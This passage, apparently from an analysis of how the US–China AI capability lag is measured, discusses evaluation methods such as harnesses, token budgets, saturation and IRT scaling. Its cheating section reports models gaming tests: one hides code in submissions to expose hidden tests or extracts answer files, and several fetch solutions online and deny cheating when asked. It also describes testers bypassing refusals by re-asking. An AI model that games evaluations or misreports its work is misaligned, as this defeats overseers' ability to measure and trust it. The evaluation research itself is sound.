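A second objection is that CAISI, a US agency, is evaluating models from America's rival. The Decoder says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". The tasks NIST lists for CAISI include representing American interests abroad and working to ensure American dominance of international standards. When CAISI evaluated earlier DeepSeek models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", in a statement reprinted by Quality Digest.

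CAISI's best defence is that it committed to its suite before it saw V4's results, so it could not drop the tests on which V4 did well. This is a real safeguard, which developers who choose among finished results lack. It doesn't remove all discretion, because CAISI already knew where Chinese models tended to be weak. In its December 2025 evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93 percent to GPT-5's 92 on one mathematics test, but 40 to GPT-5's 74 on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. An agency that wanted a large gap could have predicted that weighting cybersecurity heavily would help produce one.

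There is no sign that CAISI did this, and its later choice of tests suggests it didn't. The 15 benchmarks behind its overall comparison in July no longer included ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's worst tests. British testers, who have less of a stake in an American lead, also agreed closely with CAISI about GLM-5.2's hacking ability. This supports CAISI's cybersecurity testing, but the British testers did not check its overall figure for V4.

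The Decoder also points to the steady gap on the Artificial Analysis index. That gap is better evidence of whether the lag is changing than of how long it is, and it is compatible with a lag of eight months.

### GLM-5.2 and its two lags

CAISI's results put GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but only about four months behind in cybersecurity. CAISI fitted a separate statistical model for each comparison, so the cybersecurity result doesn't reflect GLM-5.2's performance in other areas.

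Individual scores vary even more. On the GPQA science questions and the mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.8, which was less than a month old. But GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench, far below Opus 4.8's 61 percent and no better than V4. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

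Results within a single field can conflict too. In the December 2025 evaluation, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss beat Kimi K2 Thinking on Cybench by 50 percent to 40, but lost to it on CVE-Bench, another cybersecurity test, by 42 to 51. A tester who ran only one of the two would have been wrong about which model did better on the other. Cybersecurity is a collection of skills, so the lag measured for the whole field also depends on how the tester combines the scores.

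### Kimi K3 at the top and far behind

Results for the same model can vary widely between tests. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard, according to NDTV, but UK AISI and CAISI found it far behind the best American models at hacking.

| Measure | Kimi K3's result in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Arena's coding leaderboard | first place |
| Artificial Analysis index | about 1.5 months behind, by scaling01's estimate |
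| Epoch Capabilities Index (preliminary) | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, by scaling01's estimate |
| FrontierMath, Epoch AI's hard mathematics problems | below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old |
| ExploitBench, attacks on Chrome's V8 engine | 32 percent, against 76 for the leading American models |
| The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network | step 17 of 32, against 28.5 for the leading American models |

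These results are compatible, because both tests involve writing code but a model can be good at one and poor at the other. In the Arena test, people choose which model has built the more appealing web page. In ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, a model gets a flawed version of the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and has to turn the flaw into a working attack.

The scoring rule also affects how large the gap looks. ExploitBench gives partial credit for each stage of an attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the American average as 76.2 percent, and Kimi K3 earned a little over 40 percent of that. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 reached this stage in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it in 20 on average. A tester who counted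 only complete attacks would give Kimi K3 a score of zero.

On the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had completed it in six or seven. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps, about half the attack, doesn't show that it sometimes finishes.

The gap also depends on which American models are in the comparison. In CAISI's earlier evaluation of GLM-5.2, Opus 4.8 scored 38 percent on ExploitBench, only 6 points above Kimi K3's score in the later one. Scores from the two evaluations are not exactly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent in the first and 24 percent in the second. But they suggest that Kimi K3 was much closer to a widely available American model than to the American models that were best at hacking.

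There is strong evidence that Kimi K3 was behind at building exploits, but much weaker evidence of how many months behind it was in cybersecurity as a whole, because the overall score is based only on ExploitBench.

### A lag in cybersecurity is only that

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months in 2025. The 2025 range is based on internal tests, so outsiders cannot check the trend in detail.

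The newer range is wide partly because UK AISI used two kinds of test. One kind is a narrow task that tests a specific skill, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a cipher. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind and V4 Pro was five months behind. The other kind is a simulated network that a model has to attack over many steps. On these networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that was seven months older and had not been at the cybersecurity frontier even when it was new.

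UK AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. If planning is the problem, the result reflects general skill at agent work as much as skill at cybersecurity.

The lag of four to seven months is also based on models released before a jump in frontier capabilities. GLM-5.2 matched models from November 2025 and February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed with some of the largest gains UK AISI had ever measured. UK AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat those gains. Open models could take longer to catch up with the April models than they took to catch up with the February ones.

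UK AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its figures. NDTV nevertheless reported them as a finding about Chinese models in general, without mentioning that the tests covered only cybersecurity. It quoted a technology executive who predicted that "soon there won't be a gap at all". The mistake is easy to make because UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier used other organisations' data to give an overlapping range, four to eight months, for the general gap between open and closed models.

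Government testers have continued to focus on cybersecurity since then. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and in September CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far (quoted in Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October that found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Neither evaluation shows how far behind GLM-5.3 is in other fields.

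Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic compare Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with their company's Mythos Preview and find that both models can build a complete attack without human help. If the two are equally good at it, China was only four or five months behind in this skill. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so independent confirmation would be useful.

In November, a joint report by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited Anthropic's finding and CAISI's assessment, and concluded that one can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in critical areas of national security, "particularly cybersecurity". Yet Barry's analysis using Epoch AI's cybersecurity index put the same model six to seven months behind. The report's conclusion fits the building of exploits better than cybersecurity as a whole. Network defenders may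 still need to plan for the shorter lag, because a single dangerous skill can be enough for an attack.

### A single figure contains a choice of weights

A country's lead is a set of figures, one for each field and often several within a field. To reduce them to one number, an analyst has to decide how much each field counts. A government worried about attacks on its power grid has reason to weight hacking heavily, while a company that wants cheap help with web design can ignore it. The two could calculate different leads from the same test results without either making a mistake.

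An analyst who relies on one benchmark ignores every other test. Bloomberg Intelligence presented a 3 percent gap as a record low for the American lead. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the LiveBench scores behind that figure. DeepSeek's best score was 81.1 and Anthropic's was 83.4. V4 Pro's results suggest that models 2 points apart on one benchmark can be more than 30 points apart on another.

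Combined indexes spread the weight across more tests, but their makers still choose which ones. Chinese models lost ground on the Artificial Analysis index in the autumn of 2026 after its makers changed the benchmarks, according to Tom's Hardware. The models had not become less capable. Comparing the index before and after such a change can show a growing American lead even if only the tests have changed.

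Epoch AI's index derives most of its weights from the data instead of setting them by hand. It estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply its scores rise with capability, so a test that separates models well has more influence. The choice of benchmarks still affects the score. Scaling01 got 158.3 for Kimi K3 when he predicted its score from its place on the Artificial Analysis index, and 155.5 when he calculated it from individual benchmarks. The margins of error overlap, but at Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, the difference equals more than two months of lag.

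## How test conditions change a score

Two testers can get very different scores from the same model on the same tasks because each chooses the prompt, the computing budget, the tools and where to run the model. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's best performance. Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, and this can happen by accident. Deliberate underperformance is a separate problem. Test conditions distort a comparison between countries when they affect one side's models more than the other's.

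### Prompts

Z.ai's mathematics prompt, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, changed GLM-5.2's rank. GLM-5.2 averaged 97.3 percent on CAISI's three tests with the prompt, just ahead of Opus 4.8's 96.7. Without it, GLM-5.2's score would have been 5 to 10 percent lower, roughly 4 to 9 points behind Opus 4.8.

CAISI doesn't explain why the prompt helps. The automatic grader may miss some correct answers when the model presents them in another format. The other models probably didn't get the prompt, because the mathematics scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match the ones CAISI published in May, before GLM-5.2 came out. CAISI therefore tested GLM-5.2 under conditions that suited it but probably differed from the other models'.

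### Budgets and attempts

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may use on a task, and a model that reaches the limit fails even if it could have finished with more. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* describes a UK AISI study that varied the limit across seven benchmarks. On software engineering tasks, success rates rose by about 25 percent when the limit was raised from one million tokens to ten million. On a medical benchmark, extra tokens made no difference. Extra tokens helped most where a model could check its own work, for example by running the code it had written.

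CAISI gives every model the same budget of one million weighted tokens on PortBench and on its hacking challenges, and half that on SWE-Bench Verified. The weighted total is

output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input counts text again each time the model rereads it. Suppose an agent writes 300,000 tokens, reads 500,000 new ones and rereads its earlier work until its total input reaches 20 million. It has used 300,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 815,000 weighted tokens, so it is close to the limit.

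Tests with a tight token budget may understate the American lead, because newer models gain more from extra tokens and the newest frontier models are mostly American. UK AISI found that the time horizon of frontier models rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. But a larger budget can raise scores without changing the lag. On its narrow cybersecurity tasks, UK AISI gave models five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each. When it raised the limit to 50 million and used a larger set of tasks, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro still matched the same closed models as before.

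The token budget mattered more in The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. A tester who stopped the runs early could have put GLM-5.2 four months behind, whereas UK AISI used the full 100 million tokens and found a gap of almost seven months.

A larger budget can also change the conversion from scores to months, because the frontier appears to move faster. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the frontier's time horizon on cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, based on a limit of 2.5 million tokens and an 80 percent success rate. According to The Decoder, the trend is about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens. (The article's doubling times, in days, don't fit the 4.7 months, so the direction of the change is safer than its size.)

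Models given the same token budget can cost very different amounts to run. UK AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with the American model Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model V4 Pro. One Opus 4.6 run therefore costs as much as about 71 V4 Pro runs.

Repeated attempts can narrow a gap too. Kimi K3's single success in The Last Ones is too little evidence to estimate its success rate precisely, but if its true chance is 10 percent per attempt, it has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 60 percent chance per attempt, like the best closed models, would almost certainly succeed at least once. The gap is 50 percentage points with one attempt and 35 with ten, so an attacker who can keep trying benefits less from a more reliable model.

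### The harness and ARC-AGI-3

The harness is the software that connects a model to the test. It gives the model the task, carries out the model's actions and controls how much of the earlier work the model can still access. CAISI suspects that differences in harness, prompt and budget explain why its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers'.

The harness had a much larger effect on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent with a second one, the Provider Adapter.

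The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the standard harness limited an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew past 175,000 characters.

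OpenAI kept the reasoning from one move to the next and, instead of dropping old messages, used compaction, in which the system summarises a long history and continues from the summary. With these changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 percent to 38.3 percent, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI trains its models to work with both features and uses them in its products. The Provider Adapter supplies the same kind of memory.

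Astra's results show how much this memory matters:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra did better with reasoning switched off than at maximum effort in the standard harness. The best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. In the standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with a little, which may be partly chance because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. ARC Prize's policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000. All of Astra's published runs exceeded that cap, so a model held to it would have had a smaller budget.

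News reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that only Sol's score came from the standard harness, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. With both models in the standard harness, the gap is 55 points instead of 92. Comparing an American model in its own harness with a Chinese model in the standard one could overstate the American lead in the same way.

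### Hosting and numerical precision

Whoever hosts an open-weight model can set it up badly, for example by storing its parameters at too low a precision. The full version of GLM-5.2 stores each parameter in 16 bits. An 8-bit version needs about half the memory, but rounding the parameters can make a model less accurate. CAISI used the 8-bit version because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its users.

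CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers with the settings their developers recommend. To check for mistakes, it repeated tests for which the developers had published scores. It reproduced DeepSeek's result for V4 Pro on the GPQA science questions, and Z.ai's results for GLM-5.2 on GPQA and a mathematics competition. These checks make a serious error unlikely. But both tests consist of short questions, so they are weaker evidence that the models ran properly on long agent tasks, where small errors have more time to accumulate.

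This approach works only when the tester can get the weights. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3's weights when UK AISI and CAISI evaluated the model in July, and they ran only some of their cyber tests because of how it was hosted. ARC Prize tests an open-weight model through the developer's own service if the developer offers one, and through another public provider otherwise. Testers can therefore run different versions of a model under the same name.

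### Refusals and safeguards

A model that refuses a hacking task gets no points for it, even if it could have done it. V4 Pro sometimes refused UK AISI's cyber tasks, mostly those that involved working out how a compiled program works. The testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. If they had accepted the first refusals, the score would have reflected V4 Pro's willingness to help as well as its ability.

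American models have two layers of safeguards. Model-level safeguards are a tendency to refuse that developers train into the model. System-level safeguards are separate filters that detect and block dangerous requests. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards switched off. It left the model-level safeguards on for every model, including the Chinese ones.

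Testing American models without their system-level filters makes the comparison fairer, because a downloaded Chinese model comes without such filters. But the American scores then come from models that the public cannot use. For someone who wants help with an attack, the practical American lead could be much smaller than the measured one, or even negative. CAISI gave the Chinese model GLM-5.2 ten exploit-building tasks, with up to 300 turns each, and it never refused.

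CAISI didn't test open-weight models with their model-level safeguards removed, so its results could understate what a Chinese model can do on tasks it refuses. This can't have had much effect on the exploit-building tasks, because GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of them.

### Scoring a model that cheats

A model can pass a test by finding the answer instead of doing the work, and the tester has to decide how to score the attempt. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50 percent success rate, using software tasks that take skilled people from a few minutes to about a day. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

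| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Each rule has a drawback. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate Sol, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting these attempts as successes gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and the highest is far beyond the range in which its tasks are reliable. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that Sol was probably not much better than the best existing models.

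The rule for scoring cheating could decide a comparison between countries. With a horizon of 11.3 hours, Sol is about level with Opus 4.6, which was more than four months old, and below Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A Chinese model that had the same horizon and never cheated would equal Sol under METR's usual rule. If cheating counted as success, Sol's horizon would be at least 24 times as long, or more than four and a half doublings. At UK AISI's rate for cyber tasks, 4.7 months per doubling, Sol would lead by over 21 months.

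Cheating distorts comparisons between countries if one country's models do it more. In CAISI's earlier tests on the hacking benchmark Cybench, GPT-5 found solutions online three times and OpenAI's o3 did so once. According to NIST, reviewers found no such cases for the DeepSeek and Alibaba models. By NIST's count, cheating produced at least 0.3 percent of the results, and apparently not much more, so it favoured the American models only slightly.

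Cheating is a larger problem with recent models. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models it examined tried to cheat on its cyber tests. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 percent of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the results don't show whether Chinese models cheat more or less. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand to keep cheating from inflating its published scores. Asking the models whether they cheated can't replace this review, because they often don't admit it.

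If stronger models cheat more, counting every cheating attempt as a failure would tend to shrink the leader's measured advantage. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. NIST cites an experiment by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, who gave models impossible versions of common tests and found that more capable models generally cheated more. UK AISI found no clear trend and suspects that training methods matter more than capability. METR thinks prompt wording affects how often models cheat, so a tester could change the rate by accident.

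### Equal conditions or best conditions

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of ARC-AGI-3 score, one from equal conditions to compare models under the same rules, and one from best conditions to show what each model can do with the tools and settings that suit it. The best-conditions score is closer to what a country could do with the model.

OpenAI argues for the settings it uses in its own products. A harness that discards a model's reasoning does the most harm to models that rely on that reasoning, even if the harness is the same for everyone. ARC Prize defends its standard harness because the harness allows a direct comparison between developers, and because ARC Prize believes a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games without special help.

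Take Sol's two scores on the public games, and suppose that a Chinese model scores 20 percent in the standard harness:

| Conditions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Hypothetical Chinese model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness for both | 13 | 20 | China ahead by 7 points |
| Best for each, but the Chinese model gains nothing | 38 | 20 | US ahead by 18 points |
| Best for each, and both improve by the same factor | 38 | 58 | China ahead by 19 points |

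An analyst who gave only Sol its best test conditions would also measure an 18-point American lead, and could not tell whether the second row or the third was correct. To find out, someone has to put the same effort into testing the Chinese model.

Testers do not always try to improve a model's performance. UK AISI says that its results probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it made no special attempt to do so. OpenAI, by contrast, gave METR a guide to setting up its own harness for Sol. Developers who work closely with American and British testers can explain how to get the most out of their models, so a Chinese developer without such contacts may be at a disadvantage. Further training can bring out more ability but takes more work than changing a prompt.

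CAISI combines the two approaches. On most of its agent tests, it gives all models the same agent software and token budgets. It also follows developers' recommended settings, and it used Z.ai's mathematics prompt and switched off the American filters, all of which bring models closer to their best. This is a sensible compromise for estimating capability, but a model that needs its own agent software or a larger token budget may still score below what it can do.

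No common standard settles these choices yet. CAISI wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge", and asked for comments on a draft by the end of March 2026. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, published guidance for outside testers that also covers elicitation.

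The best conditions a country can give its models also depend on how much computing power it has. The US has far more than China and could use larger computing budgets on many tasks at once, but a test with equal budgets doesn't measure that advantage. The advantage matters less for a single attack, because a cheap Chinese model can attempt it dozens of times.

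## What happens when models outgrow the tests

Good test conditions don't help if the test is too easy for both models. In CAISI's July evaluation, GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview both averaged about 97 percent on the three school mathematics tests, but GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent to Mythos Preview's 80 on PortBench, and 21 percent to 57 on ExploitBench. The mathematics tests are saturated, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that the results no longer separate them. Saturation usually makes a lead look smaller than it is, because the leading country's models reach the maximum first.

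### Why high scores are imprecise

In the one-parameter statistical model that CAISI uses, a task's information measures how much it reveals about an AI model's capability. It equals p(1 − p), where p is the AI model's chance of solving the task. Information peaks at 0.25, when the AI model solves the task half the time, and falls toward zero as p approaches 1. Success on a task that the AI model was almost certain to solve gives hardly any reason to revise the estimate of its capability.

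The information from separate tasks adds up, and the standard error of the capability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. OTIS-AIME, one of the three mathematics tests, has 30 questions. Suppose they are equally hard and a model tries each one once. If it solves half of them, the total information is 30 × 0.25 = 7.5 and the standard error is 0.37. One unit of θ equals about 174 points on CAISI's scale, so the error is about 63 points. If the model solves 97 percent, the total information is 0.87 and the error is 186 points. The last column of the table assumes 57 points of progress a month, the same rate used to convert V4's lag.

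| Share of questions solved | Information per question | Standard error in CAISI points | Standard error in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 63 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 79 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 106 | 1.9 |
| 97% | 0.029 | 186 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 319 | 5.6 |

The estimated gap between two models includes the error in both of their scores. If both solve 97 percent of the questions, the standard error of that gap is about 263 points, or more than four and a half months.

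Percentages hide this problem, because the error bar on a percentage shrinks near 100. CAISI reports GPT-5.5's score on OTIS-AIME as 100.0 percent, plus or minus 0.0. But a model that solves such questions only 90 percent of the time would still get all 30 right about once in 24 attempts. The IRT model also can't estimate capability from a perfect score alone, because a higher θ always fits it slightly better, so the estimate has to come from other tests.

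IRT partly corrects for saturation, because tasks that carry little information have little influence on the estimate. A simple average of percentages doesn't correct for it, so every saturated test pulls the measured gap towards zero.

### Ceilings and floors

CAISI puts GPT-5.5 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro. With that gap, on 30 questions that V4 solves half the time, V4 would be expected to get 15 right and GPT-5.5 to get 28. On 30 easier questions, of which V4 solves 97 percent, the expected scores are 29.1 and 29.9. The expected gap shrinks from 13 questions to less than one, although the models are the same.

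The ceiling also makes the uncertainty lopsided, because a near-perfect score rules out a much weaker model but not a much stronger one. In Epoch AI's table for its US-China comparison, the top model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154.0 on the ECI, with an interval from 151.5 to 159.4. The interval extends about twice as far above the score as below it, and at 14 points a year, the upper part represents more than four months of progress. The interval for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 145.0, is nearly even, from 142.8 to 147.0. Saturation may not be the only cause, since Alibaba's Qwen3-Max also has a lopsided interval at a score of only 145.3.

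How much a test's ceiling distorts a lag depends on how the analyst calculates the lag. CAISI's method of matching V4 with an older American model works as long as those two models score in the middle of the range, whatever the newest American model scores. A lag calculated from the gap in points between the leader and the follower needs both of their scores, so it is wrong as soon as the leader hits the ceiling. Once the follower hits the ceiling as well, matching also fails, because every strong model of the past year has about the same score.

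A test can also be too hard. If the follower solves nothing, the result gives only a minimum gap. Kimi K3, for example, completed no ExploitBench attacks. A follower that fails all 41 tasks could still have a true success rate of up to 7 percent. If the tasks are equally hard and the leader solves half of them, the gap is probably at least 450 points.

Every model scores near the bottom of the scale on a new benchmark from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes tests in 11 valuable fields, from chip design to law, and reports that the best model scores 12 percent. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* identifies that model as Claude Opus 5.5 and gives scores of 5.4 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 2.7 percent for GLM-5.3. Opus 5.5 leads GLM-5.3 by only 9 percentage points, but its odds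 of success are about five times as high. If the tasks were equally hard, that difference in odds would equal some 280 points on a scale like CAISI's.

Every model scored zero on GDPx's law tasks, and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. American models could therefore lead in law by any margin without affecting the scores. SemiAnalysis thinks safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which may also make GDPx understate the American lead.

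### How long a test lasts

New tests don't stay hard for long. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5 percent when the test was released in March 2026. By early September it was 62.7 percent with the standard harness and close to 100 percent with the other harness.

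Once the leader reaches the ceiling, its score can't rise further. Every later gain by a Chinese model on Tier 4 will then narrow the score gap, even if American models are improving faster.

The IRT model can be used to estimate roughly how long a test can measure a lead. For a model to go from solving 10 percent of equally hard tasks to solving 90 percent, its odds of success must improve 81-fold, which is about 763 points on CAISI's scale. The leader gains 57 points a month, so this takes it about 13 months. A follower eight months behind enters this range when the leader has about five months left in it, so the test measures both models well for only those five months. Before then, the follower solves less than 10 percent of the tasks, and afterwards the leader solves more than 90 percent.

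A test that mixes easy and hard tasks stays useful longer, but at any time only some of its tasks help to separate the models. This is one reason CAISI and Epoch AI combine many tests. It also means someone has to keep writing new tests, and that a lead measured over several years always depends on more than one generation of them.

### Faulty tasks

On some tests, the highest possible score is well below 100 percent because the tests mark correct answers to some tasks as wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing bugs in real software. Its reviewers examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6 percent of the set. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4 percent of those problems had checks that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that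 frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September.

These percentages imply about 82 faulty problems in a set of 500, so a model that solved every problem correctly might score only about 84 percent. CAISI runs 489 of the problems, so its version must still include at least 71 of the faulty ones, and the same model could score at most about 85 percent on it. Yet Mythos Preview scored 89.6 percent in CAISI's July evaluation and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1.

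Partial credit may explain some of the excess, because CAISI counts the share of checks that a solution passes. Models may also have memorized the exact solution that a faulty check requires, in which case the differences at the top of the table partly reflect memorization.

The low ceiling also means that the Chinese scores are closer to the maximum than they look. V4 scored 74 percent, which is about 86 percent of what a model could legitimately earn if the ceiling is 85. The small gap between V4 and the American models on this test is therefore weak evidence that they are close in software engineering, and PortBench, which shows a much wider gap, deserves more weight.

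Correcting a faulty test makes old and new scores harder to compare. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. The 5 percent score from July 2025 comes from the old version, and Astra's 97.6 percent comes from the new one. Faulty problems probably lowered the early scores, so capability may have risen somewhat less than the scores did, but the difference is far too small to change the conclusion that models outgrew the test quickly.

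### The upper limit of METR's tasks

METR's time horizon has no maximum score, so it might seem immune to saturation. But the method needs tasks near the limit of what a model can do. METR fits this curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula resembles CAISI's, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. If a model solves nearly all the tasks, the data barely constrain h.

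In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of the 228 take 16 hours or longer. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it could only estimate the model's horizon as "at least 16 hours". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

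The estimates were already fragile below 16 hours. In March, METR (2026) examined how much the results depend on analytical choices. The main example was Opus 4.6, then the top model, which had a horizon of just under 12 hours.

| Change to the data or method | Effect on Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only the private tasks | falls to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as solved | falls to about 9 hours |
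| Fit other reasonable curves | varies by a factor of about 1.5 |
| Correct for errors in human times | perhaps 30 percent lower, possibly anywhere from 0 to 60 percent |

The effect of removing the public tasks comes almost entirely from five AI research tasks, known as RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four of them. On one, it succeeded every time, while Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine. Even so, so few tasks changed the result by 40 percent. At METR's estimates of 89 to 131 days per doubling, that equals two to three months of progress.

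Surprisingly, better results on short tasks lower the horizon in the second row of the table. This is because occasional failures on very easy tasks make METR's fitted curve slope more gently. Without those failures, the best-fitting curve is steeper and crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length. The effect is especially strong for models whose horizons are close to the suite's longest tasks, because the suite has few long tasks to constrain that end of the curve.

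Some of these errors would cancel in a comparison between countries. To turn horizons into a lag, an analyst counts the doublings between two models and multiplies by the doubling time. If the leader's horizon is 12 hours and the follower's is three, they are two doublings apart, a lag of six to nine months. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But if every horizon is 2.3 times too long, the two models are still two doublings apart. The doubling time changes by less than 10 percent in all the paper's variations.

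The errors don't cancel if they are concentrated in the longest tasks, because those tasks mostly affect the leader. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relies on estimates for the others. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would distort the doubling time itself, but he couldn't test this.

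Doublings in task length also vary in how much difficulty they add. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with a form of IRT that lets the data determine how difficulty rises with human time. For AI models, 30-minute tasks are barely harder than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An analyst who applies one doubling time to the whole range could overestimate a lead in months at one end and underestimate it at the other.

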